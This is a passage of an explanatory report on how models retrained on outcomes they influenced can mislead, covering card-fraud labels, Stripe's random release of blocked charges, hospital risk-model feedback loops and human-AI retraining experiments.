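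Daily results varied widely, and alert precision peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards. Precision rose that month because there was more fraud to find, though a manager might have credited the model.

### Why pooling does worse

The 2014–15 data had about 185,000 payments a day, so eight days of delayed labels covered about 1.5 million payments. A week of investigators' verdicts covered the recent payments on just 700 cards, so the verdicts are a tiny minority of a training set that pools them with the delayed labels.

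The payments that investigators have checked are the most relevant training examples. Most genuine payments look nothing like fraud, so a model trained on all payments mainly learns to separate fraud from ordinary shopping. Investigators check only payments that look suspicious, and the difficult part is separating the frauds from the false alarms. Their verdicts include many false alarms, but a pooled model's training data contains few of them, because the researchers trained each tree on all the frauds and a random selection of genuine payments, which would consist almost entirely of ordinary shopping.

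A second version of the experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained eight small models, each on one day of delayed labels, and combined them with the verdict model. Alert precision in 2014–15 was 66% when all nine models had equal weight and 77% when the verdict model had half the total weight. Choosing the best weight for each day with hindsight barely improved on an equal split between the two kinds of label.

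More surprisingly, the ideal model's alerts were less precise than those of the model trained only on verdicts, even though the ideal model's labels were complete, correct and recent. The ideal model ranked payments better overall, while the verdict model ranked them worst of the five. Training on a biased sample therefore improved the ranking at the top of the list but worsened it elsewhere. A firm that used only the verdict model and lowered its threshold far would be relying on the part of the ranking where that model is weak.

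The age of the delayed labels also matters, because fraudsters change their methods. To test this, the researchers joined months from different parts of the year to create an abrupt drift in the data. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% with separate models and by 12.5% with delayed labels alone.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to correct the bias in the verdicts by giving more weight to payments that investigators were less likely to check. With this weighting, the verdict model's alert precision in 2014–15 fell from 73% to 68%. The weighted version also used a different kind of random forest, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. But precision probably fell because investigators checked the payments most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gave those payments the least weight. A more basic problem is that payments far down the ranking had no chance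 of an alert, so no checked payment could represent them, however much weight it was given.

### When only the top cases get checked

Card firms can tolerate this bias partly because they learn about frauds further down the list when cardholders dispute charges. Insurers don't learn about missed frauds this way, since nobody disputes a fraudulent claim that the insurer has paid. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud.

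Each simulated claim had two characteristics, both between 0 and 1, and the model had to learn a weight for how strongly each one indicated fraud. Both true weights were 1. The insurer always picked a claim on which both characteristics had their maximum value, so the results revealed only the sum of the weights, and weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would have fitted just as well. After 1,000 investigations, the model had settled on the wrong weights.

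Revelas and colleagues then had the simulated insurer choose claims at random, giving likelier frauds a higher chance of selection, and the model learned the right weights. A real insurer's top-ranked claims would vary more than the simulated ones, which should make the problem less extreme. The simulation did not measure how many frauds an insurer would miss by investigating less suspicious claims in place of more suspicious ones.

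Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore requests to check payments chosen only because the answers would be informative, since every such check takes time away from a likelier fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless added to the same two-model design a method for choosing which payments to check.

### Measuring errors among blocked charges

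The model in the Dal Pozzolo study scored payments that had already gone through, so cardholders could still dispute fraudulent ones that investigators had missed. Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, uses a model to block risky charges before they complete. Nobody can dispute a blocked charge, so Stripe cannot tell directly whether it was fraudulent.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat, a manager at Stripe, explained how blocking charges affects retraining. In the example, a model trained on 2013 data blocked every charge scoring above 50. A year later, a new model built the same way on newer data did much worse, because the first model had blocked much of the fraud that the second needed to learn from. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat did not think that explained such a large drop. An earlier summary by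 Manapat adds that the fraud left in the data is disproportionately of the kinds the old model was bad at catching, which biases the new model towards those kinds.

Stripe's solution was to release a small random share of the charges it would otherwise have blocked, and wait to see whether cardholders disputed them. Suppose a firm's classifier marks 1,000 charges for blocking, and the firm releases a random 5% of them. Of those 50 charges, 20 prove legitimate and 30 fraudulent. Each had a 1-in-20 chance of release, so each represents 20 of the marked charges. The firm can estimate that $20 \times 20 = 400$ of the 1,000 charges were legitimate, so the classifier's blocking decisions had a precision of about 60%.

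This is inverse-probability weighting, the method Vishwakarma and colleagues used for their random checks of unflagged inputs. The weighting also gives an estimate of recall. If cardholders dispute 150 payments that the model allowed, the model caught about 600 of about 750 frauds, or 80%. When the firm retrains the model, it gives each released charge a weight of 20 and each ordinary payment a weight of 1, so that the training data resemble what the firm would have seen if it had blocked nothing.

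Weighting works here, although it failed on the investigators' verdicts, because the firm itself sets the chance that each blocked charge is released. The firm therefore knows that chance exactly, and it never sets it to zero.

Even when a fraud detection system is accurate, a large share of the payments it blocks may be legitimate. According to Stripe's *How we built it* (2023), the company wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments, and about one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent. If both figures describe the same stream of attempted payments, a million payments would include about 1,000 fraudulent ones and about as many legitimate ones that were wrongly blocked. Even if the system caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

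### Where to spend the releases

Releasing every blocked charge at the same rate wastes money on obvious fraud. Manapat recommended releasing more charges just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Suppose the firm in the example does this with its 1,000 blocked charges:

| Score | Blocked charges | Chance of release | Released | Legitimate among those released | Estimated legitimate among all blocked |
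|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70 | 600 | 10% | 60 | 35 | 350 |
| Above 70 | 400 | 2% | 8 | 1 | 50 |

The firm lets through 32 frauds, about as many as before, but learns the outcomes of twice as many charges near the threshold. It can now estimate that raising the threshold to 70 would let through about 350 more legitimate charges and about 250 more frauds. Because the firm records each charge's score and chance of release, it can use the same data to compare many thresholds or new models.

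The estimate for the upper band is very weak, however, because it rests on one legitimate charge with a weight of 50. It would have been zero with no such charge and 100 with two. Stripe ran into this problem when it tracked precision and recall over the previous 90 days. The figures jumped whenever one very heavily weighted charge entered or left the period.

Even the simple 5% version gives an imprecise estimate. If 20 of 50 released charges are legitimate, the 95% confidence interval for the share of blocked charges that were legitimate is about 27–54%, or roughly 270 to 540 charges. With ten times as many charges and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 36–44%. A large processor can therefore get useful estimates from a small release rate, but a small shop might need years to collect enough data.

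These intervals also assume that the charges are independent. But a thief may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat advised treating a whole payment session as one event and releasing or blocking all of it. Stripe's example allowed about 60 days for disputes to arrive, so the estimate describes the model's performance about two months earlier. If a cardholder never notices a fraud, the firm will count the charge as legitimate and overestimate its wrongful blocks.

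### What a release can cost

In the 5% example, the firm knowingly lets through about 30 frauds. If they average $100 each, that costs $3,000, and 20 legitimate customers complete their purchases. Manapat suggested giving the evaluation a fixed budget, such as $10,000 of fraud a month. But the merchant usually bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a charge, so a payment processor has to decide whether merchants should pay for its measurements.

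Releasing some blocked items at random is acceptable for card payments because each loss is limited and can be repaid. It would be unacceptable for a system that blocks, say, instructions for making a biological weapon. If one blocked item in 1,000 would lead to a death, releasing 5% at random would cause on average one death for every 20,000 items blocked. Lowering the release rate for the most dangerous items reduces the harm but makes the estimate less reliable for those items. If those items are never released, the random releases provide no information about them.

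In many such cases, a person can judge the blocked item without releasing it. For example, a moderator can usually tell from a post whether it breaks a rule. Payments are harder to judge because a purchase made with a stolen card can look normal, but an investigator can still phone the cardholder.

A firm can also infer the missing outcomes from similar payments. *SR-Fraud* (2026) used payments from a lower risk level as stand-ins for blocked ones when deciding which charges to release. This raised recall by 12.3 percentage points over an existing model, compared with 15.0 points when the system had the true labels. Both versions chose the same type of charge to release. According to the paper, the method does not identify the true outcome of any individual blocked payment. It also depends on blocked payments resembling the stand-ins, which a firm can't confirm without observing the outcomes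 of some blocked payments.

### Random checks and old evidence

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes using random audits to decide which payments a model may handle without a person. The system can automatically approve low-scoring payments only if recent audits show, with a margin for sampling error, that fraud among them is below a set limit. Automatic blocking has to pass a similar test, and analysts review everything else.

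Deng simulated the audits on public datasets with known labels. In one example from an online payment dataset, 6,643 audits had found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.3%. Adding a margin for error raised this to 1.9%, just under the 2% limit, so the system could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments automatically. Analysts reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, so people still checked about a quarter of all payments.

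Raising the audit rate sometimes reduced the share of payments people had to check. On the same dataset, they had to check 27.0% of payments at an audit rate of 5% but 23.2% at 10%, because the additional evidence allowed the system to approve more payments. At an audit rate of 30%, the audits themselves pushed the total up to 37.6%. Deng allowed automatic blocking only if at most 5% of blocked payments were legitimate, and in the main tests on both payment datasets, the audits never provided enough evidence to justify it.

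These results assume that the risk has not changed since the audits. Deng proves that no procedure can guarantee the current error rate from old labels without some assumption about how fast the risk can change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that monitoring incoming payments without labels can detect that payments look different, but can't directly detect that familiar-looking payments have become more likely to be fraudulent.

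When Deng assumed that the fraud rate could rise each day by 2.5% of the limit, or 0.05 percentage points, the share of online payments the system could handle automatically fell from 84.4% to 5.4%. Older labels leave more time for the rate to rise, so a firm that waits two months for disputes would have trouble passing this test without faster verdicts from investigators.

### Money laundering has no cardholder

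Banks and insurers also use investigators to check money laundering alerts, but no victim reads a statement and reports the cases investigators miss, as happens with card fraud. *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that financial institutions rarely get prompt confirmation from the authorities, if they get any at all, and that investigators may wrongly close a real case. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of insurance claims, found no public court record of a money laundering prosecution for any of the reported cases in its data. Its labels were the insurer's own conclusions after limited investigations. A model trained on these labels learns to predict which cases investigators will find suspicious, and no later evidence shows how often the investigators were wrong.

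*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a month-long deployment of a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Three analysts reviewed its alerts, and the yield rate was 89%, compared with 61% for the older rule-based system. But the new system also gave analysts a language model's explanation of why each account looked suspicious, which they said made alerts easier to judge. The explanations may also have made the analysts more likely to agree with the alerts, which could account for part of the increase. A second review without the explanations could test this.

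## A hospital risk model retrained on outcomes it influenced

A hospital risk model can affect the outcomes it predicts, because doctors may treat patients according to its predictions. A fraud model's score, by contrast, has no effect on whether a payment was fraudulent. If the hospital later retrains its model on those patients' outcomes, the training data will partly reflect the model's earlier predictions.

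Hospitals have good reasons to retrain risk models. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of heart surgery, quickly became outdated because patients' results were improving. Its replacement came about 13 years after the original. But in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) found that developers usually freeze a medical model at deployment and rarely update it. They argue for systems that keep learning after deployment and are constantly monitored.

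Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated one way that retraining a model on outcomes it influenced can go wrong. In their example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care is dying. Doctors switch the patient to palliative care, which aims for comfort rather than a cure, and the patient dies. The hospital's records now show a death that the model predicted, so the false positive looks like a correct prediction.

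### How a false positive becomes a recorded death

The simulation gives each patient a true label $y$, which is 1 if the patient died in the original records and 0 otherwise. The model flags every patient whose score reaches the threshold. The label that goes into the new training data then follows a simple rule:

- A patient with $y = 1$ gets a recorded label of 1.
- A patient with $y = 0$ whom the model did not flag gets a recorded label of 0.
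- A patient with $y = 0$ whom the model flagged gets a recorded label of 1 with probability $p$, and otherwise 0.

The value of $p$ depends on how often doctors follow a wrong prediction and how often following it causes the predicted outcome. Most of the experiments used the worst case, $p = 1$, in which every false positive becomes a recorded death. This represents a fully automated hospital where nobody questions the model.

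The data came from MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Adam and colleagues used about 31,000 records with 48 features each, and the model had to predict death within 48 hours. The retraining loop worked as follows:

1. Train a model on patients from 1996 to 1998.
2. Apply it to the next year's patients, starting with 1999, and change their labels according to the rule.
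3. Add these records to the training data, retrain the model from scratch and set its threshold again.
4. Test the new model on the following year's patients, and repeat the process up to 2019.

### Why the records look better

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would die under normal treatment. The model flags 70 of these 100, along with 171 of the other 900, a false positive rate of 19%. With $p = 1$, all 171 die.

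| | Under normal treatment | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 271 |
| Precision | 70 of 241 (29%) | 241 of 241 (100%) |
| Recall | 70 of 100 (70%) | 241 of 271 (89%) |
| False positive rate | 19% | 0% |
| All predictions that were right | 80% | 97% |

When the hospital retrains the model, the new version learns that patients like the 171 usually die. It gives similar patients higher scores, so some who would have fallen below the threshold now reach it. After enough updates, the model is largely predicting its own earlier outputs. Its measured performance can stay stable or improve throughout, because each new set of errors also changes the labels used to evaluate it.

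A real hospital would notice if deaths nearly tripled. But with $p = 0.05$, the same model would cause about nine additional deaths among the 1,000 patients, which managers could mistake for a bad year.

A loop like this can start even when the model's first prediction was accurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on patients from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for someone with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. Other transplant patients also go without ECMO and die, and after retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.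 If ECMO has improved in the meantime, the hospital's records cannot show that it would now save some of these patients.

Hospitals often test a model before deployment with a silent trial. As *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains, the model makes predictions about current patients, but staff do not see the predictions. In the example above, a silent trial could correctly measure the 19% false positive rate. But nobody can act on a hidden prediction, so $p$ is zero during the trial and the model's errors never enter the labels. The trial therefore gives no information about how the model will perform once doctors use it and the hospital retrains it.

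### Choosing a threshold for later years

Developers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, but two thresholds with similar F1 can have very different false positive rates. On the invented content platform, F1 was 0.60 at the lower threshold and 0.62 at the higher one, while the false positive rate fell from 1.5% to 0.3%.

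On the MIMIC-IV data, the threshold with the highest F1 had a false positive rate of 0.19. On two other datasets, which Adam and colleagues used to predict income and credit risk, the rates were 0.12 and 0.36, respectively. They proposed that developers set aside some data, simulate many updates at each candidate threshold, and choose the threshold with the best average performance.

If there is too little data for that, doctors can decide on the lowest acceptable performance, and the developer can choose the threshold that achieves it with the lowest false positive rate. Adam and colleagues tested this simpler method with a false positive rate of 0.09. In the example of 1,000 patients, that rate would reduce false deaths from 171 to 81.

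They compared it with resetting the threshold to maximise F1 after every update. After 2002, the models with the lower false positive rate ranked patients more accurately on average. Maximising F1 gave a higher F1 at first. But for a large neural network with four hidden layers, the simpler method gave a higher F1 by the end, even though it wasn't designed to maximise it. A hospital that compared the two thresholds only at launch would have picked the one that did worse later.

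No single false positive rate is safe for every task. If 99% of patients survive, a rate of 1% gives false labels to 0.99% of all patients. If only 1% survive, the same rate affects 0.01%. Whether to raise or lower the threshold also depends on which errors change the outcome. Raising it helps here because only false positives can alter the labels, but lowering it would help if false negatives altered them instead.

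Adam and colleagues also tried to keep the false positive rate at 0.09 after each update. That would be difficult in a real hospital with a high $p$, because the recorded outcomes would hide most of the false positives. The hospital would need some outcomes or judgments that the model had not influenced.

### Correcting half the errors

Raising the threshold reduces false positives, while lowering $p$ means that fewer of them become false labels. Adam and colleagues compared the two effects using one model with a false positive rate of 0.2 and $p = 0.5$, and another with a rate of 0.1 and $p = 1$. Both began with about the same number of false labels, but the first model remained considerably more accurate over the years.

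The difference lies in which patients get the false labels. Suppose the first model wrongly flags 180 of 900 survivors. With $p = 0.5$, a random half of these 180 get the correct label. The retraining data then contain similar patients with different labels, and the correct labels partly offset the false ones. Raising the threshold instead removes the 90 lowest-scoring false positives, while the 90 highest-scoring ones are all recorded as deaths. The model was already most confident about these patients, and the new data contain few correct labels for similar patients to offset the false ones.

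Similarly, users who made random mistakes did much less damage to the email classifiers than one who repeated the same mistake. Adam and colleagues conclude that correcting labels afterwards can work better than raising the threshold, and that a hospital can do both.

But real doctors do not correct errors at random. They may readily reject a borderline prediction and trust a very confident one. Their corrections would then have much the same effect as raising the threshold. The simulation also assumes that a wrong prediction can be undone, but a doctor can't correct the label of a patient who has already died. In practice, a lower $p$ would have to come mostly from doctors questioning predictions before acting on them.

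The results at $p = 1$ are best read as an upper limit on the damage from false positives in this setting. Doctors would surely ignore many wrong predictions of death, and some patients would survive even if doctors acted on those predictions. The simulation also leaves out cases where a correct prediction changes the outcome. Adam and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for every combination of model and data.

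### Model size and update schedule

A larger model can learn more complex patterns, including patterns in false labels. Adam and colleagues compared five models, ranging from logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the features, to a network with four hidden layers. Without error amplification, the largest network did better than logistic regression once it had enough data. With amplification and an initial false positive rate of 0.2, logistic regression lost much less accuracy over time. At a rate of 0.1, model size made no clear difference.

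Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, are standard ways to keep a large network from fitting its training data too closely. Both also greatly reduced the damage to the four-layer network at a false positive rate of 0.2.

In a separate experiment, Adam and colleagues shuffled the records and retrained the model after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 new ones. The schedule made no significant difference when each update used all the data collected so far, but frequent updates made the model worse when each used only the latest 5,000 records. The original training data contained no labels that the model had influenced, so dropping it increased the share of false labels in the data that remained.

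A hospital may want to discard old records because treatments change, but those records may be the only ones its model has not influenced. If the hospital kept them for comparison, it could at least check whether newer versions of the model had become worse at predicting the outcomes of earlier patients.

### Trying to find the false labels

A hospital can estimate how many false labels it has without knowing which ones they are. If the false positive rate is $\gamma$ and the records show $N$ survivors, then with $p = 1$ the expected number of false deaths is

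$$\frac{\gamma N}{1-\gamma}.$$

The example hospital recorded 729 survivors. With $\gamma = 0.19$, the formula gives the correct answer of 171. The hospital would have to measure $\gamma$ before deployment, for instance in a silent trial, and assume it had not changed since.

Finding the individual false labels is much harder. Adam and colleagues tested two methods that measure how much each record helps or harms the model's accuracy on separate data, and a simpler one that removes the positive records the model was least confident about. On the income data, all three methods found randomly placed false labels better than chance. False labels created by the model's errors were harder to find, as expected, since they agree with the model's existing predictions. On the credit data, no method found these labels better than chance.

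The most effective remedy on the MIMIC-IV data was to leave every flagged patient out of the retraining data. In the example, this would remove 241 records and leave 30 deaths and 729 survivors, all correctly labelled. But deaths would make up 4% of the remaining records, and most of the patients with the clearest signs of dying would be missing. The model would depend on its original training data to recognise such patients.

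In card fraud detection, the flagged cases were the most useful for training because investigators could find out whether they were fraudulent. But for a patient in palliative care, nobody can observe what would have happened with full treatment.

Two other remedies kept the flagged patients in the training data. The better one gave less weight to training records that seemed to reduce accuracy on a trusted set of labels, but it slowed learning when there was no error amplification. The other accounts for a known rate of false labels during training, using a statistical method that Jerry Hausman and colleagues developed for survey data. If 20% of survivors have false labels, for example, training treats a predicted risk of 50% as 60%, so it raises the model's scores less. Adam and colleagues recommend this method because it takes little computation and is easy to add, although it helped less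 on the income data.

They also suggest asking doctors, for a random sample of patients, to make their own prediction before they see the model's and again immediately afterwards. The difference would directly measure how much the model influenced the doctor. The hospital could then exclude from retraining the cases where the model's prediction appeared unreliable.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

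A correct warning can also change the outcome, with the opposite effect on the records. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When doctors respond to a correct warning by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

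If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version learns to rate patients with these warning signs as low risk. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) call this "updating away useful signals" in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*. A rule that raised the threshold until most warnings appeared correct would cause the same problem, because it would remove some of the warnings that had prevented harm.

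This loop can partly correct itself. Once the warnings stop, some patients go without early treatment and their blood pressure falls, so a later update may enable the model to detect the danger again, though too late for those patients. Error amplification has no such correction, because when a patient dies after a wrong prediction, the death appears to confirm it.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) simulated the effect of successful interventions using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. The researchers varied how often doctors followed the models and how well the resulting treatment worked. They kept recall at 90%, so any loss of accuracy appeared as more false alarms. After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged.

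One model can also distort the data used to train another. In the same study, a model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers trained it after a kidney injury model was in use. Preventing kidney injury can also prevent a later death, so patients with the familiar signs of risk die less often. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the lead researcher, Akhil Vaid, recommends that hospitals record which patients a model's predictions have affected. Without that record, later developers can't tell which outcomes to treat with caution.

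### Measuring a model whose warnings work

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm patients while still ranking their risks accurately, and that a less accurate ranking after deployment may mean the model is helping. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Davis and colleagues found signs that readmissions were falling relative to the number a model predicted. They point out that this could mean the hospital was preventing more readmissions or that the model's predictions had become less accurate.

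*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes estimating how the model would have performed if its warnings had changed nothing. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and a model warns of septic shock in 200 of them. Without the warnings, 100 of the 200 would have gone into shock. Treatment prompted by the warnings prevents 60 of these cases.

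| | Without the warnings' effect | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Shock among the 200 flagged patients | 100 | 40 |
| Shock among the other 800 | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 50% | 20% |
| Recall | 83% | 67% |

The correction starts with the effect of treatment. Suppose the share of patients who get the treatment rises from 5% to 17% after the model arrives, and the treatment lowers the risk of shock by 50 percentage points among those who get it. The model's effect on the overall rate of shock is then

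$$-0.5 \times (0.17 - 0.05) = -0.06,$$

or 60 fewer cases per 1,000 patients. To recover the precision, the hospital divides this effect by the share of patients flagged, 0.2, and subtracts the result from the recorded precision:

$$0.20 - \frac{-0.06}{0.2} = 0.50.$$

In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, recorded precision was off by about 65% of its true value when the model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points. The corrected figures closely followed the true ones. A hospital could also use the method to choose a new threshold by repeating the calculation at each possible one.

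The difficult part is estimating how well the treatment works. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a useful treatment look harmful. The hospital must account for every important difference between the two groups, and it cannot test whether it has. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its warnings and makes one prediction per patient. If doctors also looked at the scores of unflagged patients, the correction could be wrong.

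An earlier monitoring method by Feng and colleagues looks for a sudden change in a model's accuracy. Ansari and colleagues note that the method became less effective in simulations as doctors trusted the model more. This is a serious drawback because greater trust also makes the recorded outcomes more misleading.

### Leaving some patients to chance

Hospitals can avoid some of these assumptions by deciding at random which patients the model influences. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of models that affect the outcomes they predict, describes setting aside a group who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. The hospital can retrain on their outcomes because the model did not influence them, as with the payments Stripe released at random. But once doctors rely on a useful model, withholding its warnings may put patients at risk.

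If a hospital gives an intervention to everyone above a threshold, it can't solve the problem by reweighting its existing records, because no patient above the threshold went without the intervention. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, therefore studied a randomised trial at Michigan Medicine. The hospital already phoned some patients after discharge to help prevent readmission, and the trial randomly assigned 1,518 patients to receive a call or not. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer risk model predicted readmission better than its current one.

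The usual method compares the models only on patients who received no call. It needed more than 1,000 patients in the trial, 423 of them without a call, for an 80% chance of detecting the newer model's modest advantage. Chen and colleagues also used the patients who received calls. They estimated each patient's risk without a call and the effect a call would have, then weighted the called patients so that their outcomes resembled those expected without a call. This method needed only 200 patients. Averaging the results from the two groups needed about 500, but could favour the wrong model because the calls had changed some outcomes.

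Changes to the threshold can also help researchers estimate the effect of pairing a model with a treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) builds on a method that compares patients just above a treatment threshold with similar patients just below it. A patient with a 12% risk might receive treatment while the threshold is 10%, but a later patient with the same risk might not after it rises to 15%. The method can use such differences even if the hospital updates the model during the study. It would not work if doctors could alter a patient's data to push the score over the threshold.

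Other tests detect only whether a model is changing its outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) presents one that gives a yes-or-no answer after a set number of cases, and a hospital could repeat it regularly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes another that can distinguish drift caused by the model from drift with other causes. Either test could show a hospital that its latest outcomes need adjustment before retraining, but neither would recover the outcomes the hospital failed to observe.

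### Rules for updating a model in use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get advance approval for certain updates to an AI medical device. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that the manufacturer describe the planned changes, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews this plan with the device application. If it approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some other changes still require a new application.

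Such a plan could cover yearly retraining or a new threshold, but its value depends on the data used to test each update. If those data include false labels that the previous version created, a worse model could pass the test. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds that US and European regulators stress monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance.

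Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, addresses this problem in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove or minimize the risk that biased outputs feed into the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. This clearly applies to a model that updates itself in use. It is less clear whether it applies to one that stays frozen between yearly replacements, although Adam and colleagues found that yearly retraining was enough to cause error amplification.

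These requirements do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. They take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, including those on medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were running late. It also says the Commission should be able to limit specific requirements for some products if existing product law provides at least the same protection.

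## Experiments on retraining with human decisions the model influenced

The hospital simulation represented doctors with a fixed probability. Real people are less predictable and may improve on a model's recommendation, copy it or replace it with something worse. If the next model learns from their decisions, its quality depends on which of these they do most. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) developed a theory of this loop and tested part of it in an experiment with 1,408 people.

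Their main example is a healthcare company whose model suggests diagnoses to doctors. Establishing the true diagnosis for every patient would cost too much, so the company treats the doctors' decisions as correct:

1. The company deploys a model, and doctors see its suggestion before deciding on a diagnosis.
2. The company trains a new model to match the doctors' decisions as closely as possible.
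3. It deploys the new model, and the process repeats.

In this loop, the model affects the recorded diagnosis but not the patient's illness. The company can measure how often the model and the doctors agree, but not how often they are right.

### Where the loop settles

Sühr and colleagues describe the loop with a curve that gives, for each level of model quality, the average quality of the decisions people make with that model's help. They assume that each new model reproduces people's decisions perfectly, so it will be better than the previous model if people improved on that model's recommendations, and worse if they did worse. The loop settles at a stable point, where people's decisions are on average exactly as good as the recommendations.

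A stable model can still be inaccurate. For example, if reviewers accept every recommendation, every model is stable, including one that is wrong half the time. For a less extreme case, suppose that when a model is right on $m$% of items, the reviewers using it are right on $40 + 0.5m$%. The table shows results for two companies, one starting with a weak model and the other with a strong one.

| | Weak start: model | Weak start: reviewers | Strong start: model | Strong start: reviewers |
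|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 70% | 90% | 85% |
| After one update | 70% | 75% | 85% | 82.5% |
| After two updates | 75% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Eventually | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Retraining improves the weak model and makes the strong one worse. Before the strong model is retrained, reviewers must change at least 5 of every 100 recommendations, because their accuracy differs from the model's by five points. By the end, they might change none. A manager who tracked only the number of corrections would think the model had improved, even though it had lost ten points of accuracy.

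Some curves have several stable points, and the quality of the first model determines which one the loop reaches. A company can't tell how good its stable point is without an independent way to check which decisions were right. Sühr and colleagues suggest having outside experts verify diagnoses, following up with patients, or at least training only on decisions that are very likely to be right.

### The knapsack experiment

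To measure such a curve, Sühr and colleagues needed a task with known answers. They chose the knapsack problem. Participants were given 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pick the most valuable combination without exceeding a weight limit. People find this hard, but a computer can calculate the exact best answer. The researchers scored each answer by its value as a percentage of the best possible value.

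The study recruited participants online in the United Kingdom and gave each one ten problems, with three minutes for each. It excluded 119 people who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button, leaving 1,289. Some participants worked alone, while others saw recommendations from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%. The screen showed the values of both the recommended combination and the participant's own, so they were easy to compare.

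People working alone scored 90.9% on average. Those with the weakest model scored 89.4%, far better than the model's recommendations and slightly worse than people working alone, though the second difference could easily be chance. Those with the strongest model scored 92.6%, only about half a point above its recommendations, which could also be chance. Sühr and colleagues therefore treat 92% as a stable point and conclude that a company could start with any model in this range and end up there.

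The loop would probably reach that point quickly, because the recommendations had little effect on people's answers. A model 20 points better raised their scores by only about three points. If people's scores rose in a straight line between the two extremes, a first model at 72% would lead to a second at about 89% and a third at about 92%. The benefit would be small, since people working alone already scored almost 91%.

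Participants sometimes submitted an answer worth less than the model's recommendation. With better models, they followed the recommendations more often, but when they did not, their own answers were more likely to be worse than the recommendation. If everyone had submitted the better of the two answers, the stable point would have been higher. Software could easily make that choice in a knapsack problem, but not for a diagnosis, which has no visible score.

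Paying people more for good answers didn't improve their scores. Everyone who averaged at least 70% earned £2, plus a bonus of 0p, 2p, 10p or 20p, depending on their group, for each percentage point above that. The groups' average scores ranged from 88.6% to 90% and didn't differ significantly, and the group with the largest bonus had the lowest average. But the researchers varied the bonus only for people working alone, so money might still affect how carefully people compare their answers with a recommendation.

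The 92% estimate also depends on the measure of quality. When Sühr and colleagues counted only perfect answers, people improved on all six models, so there was no stable point in the range they tested.

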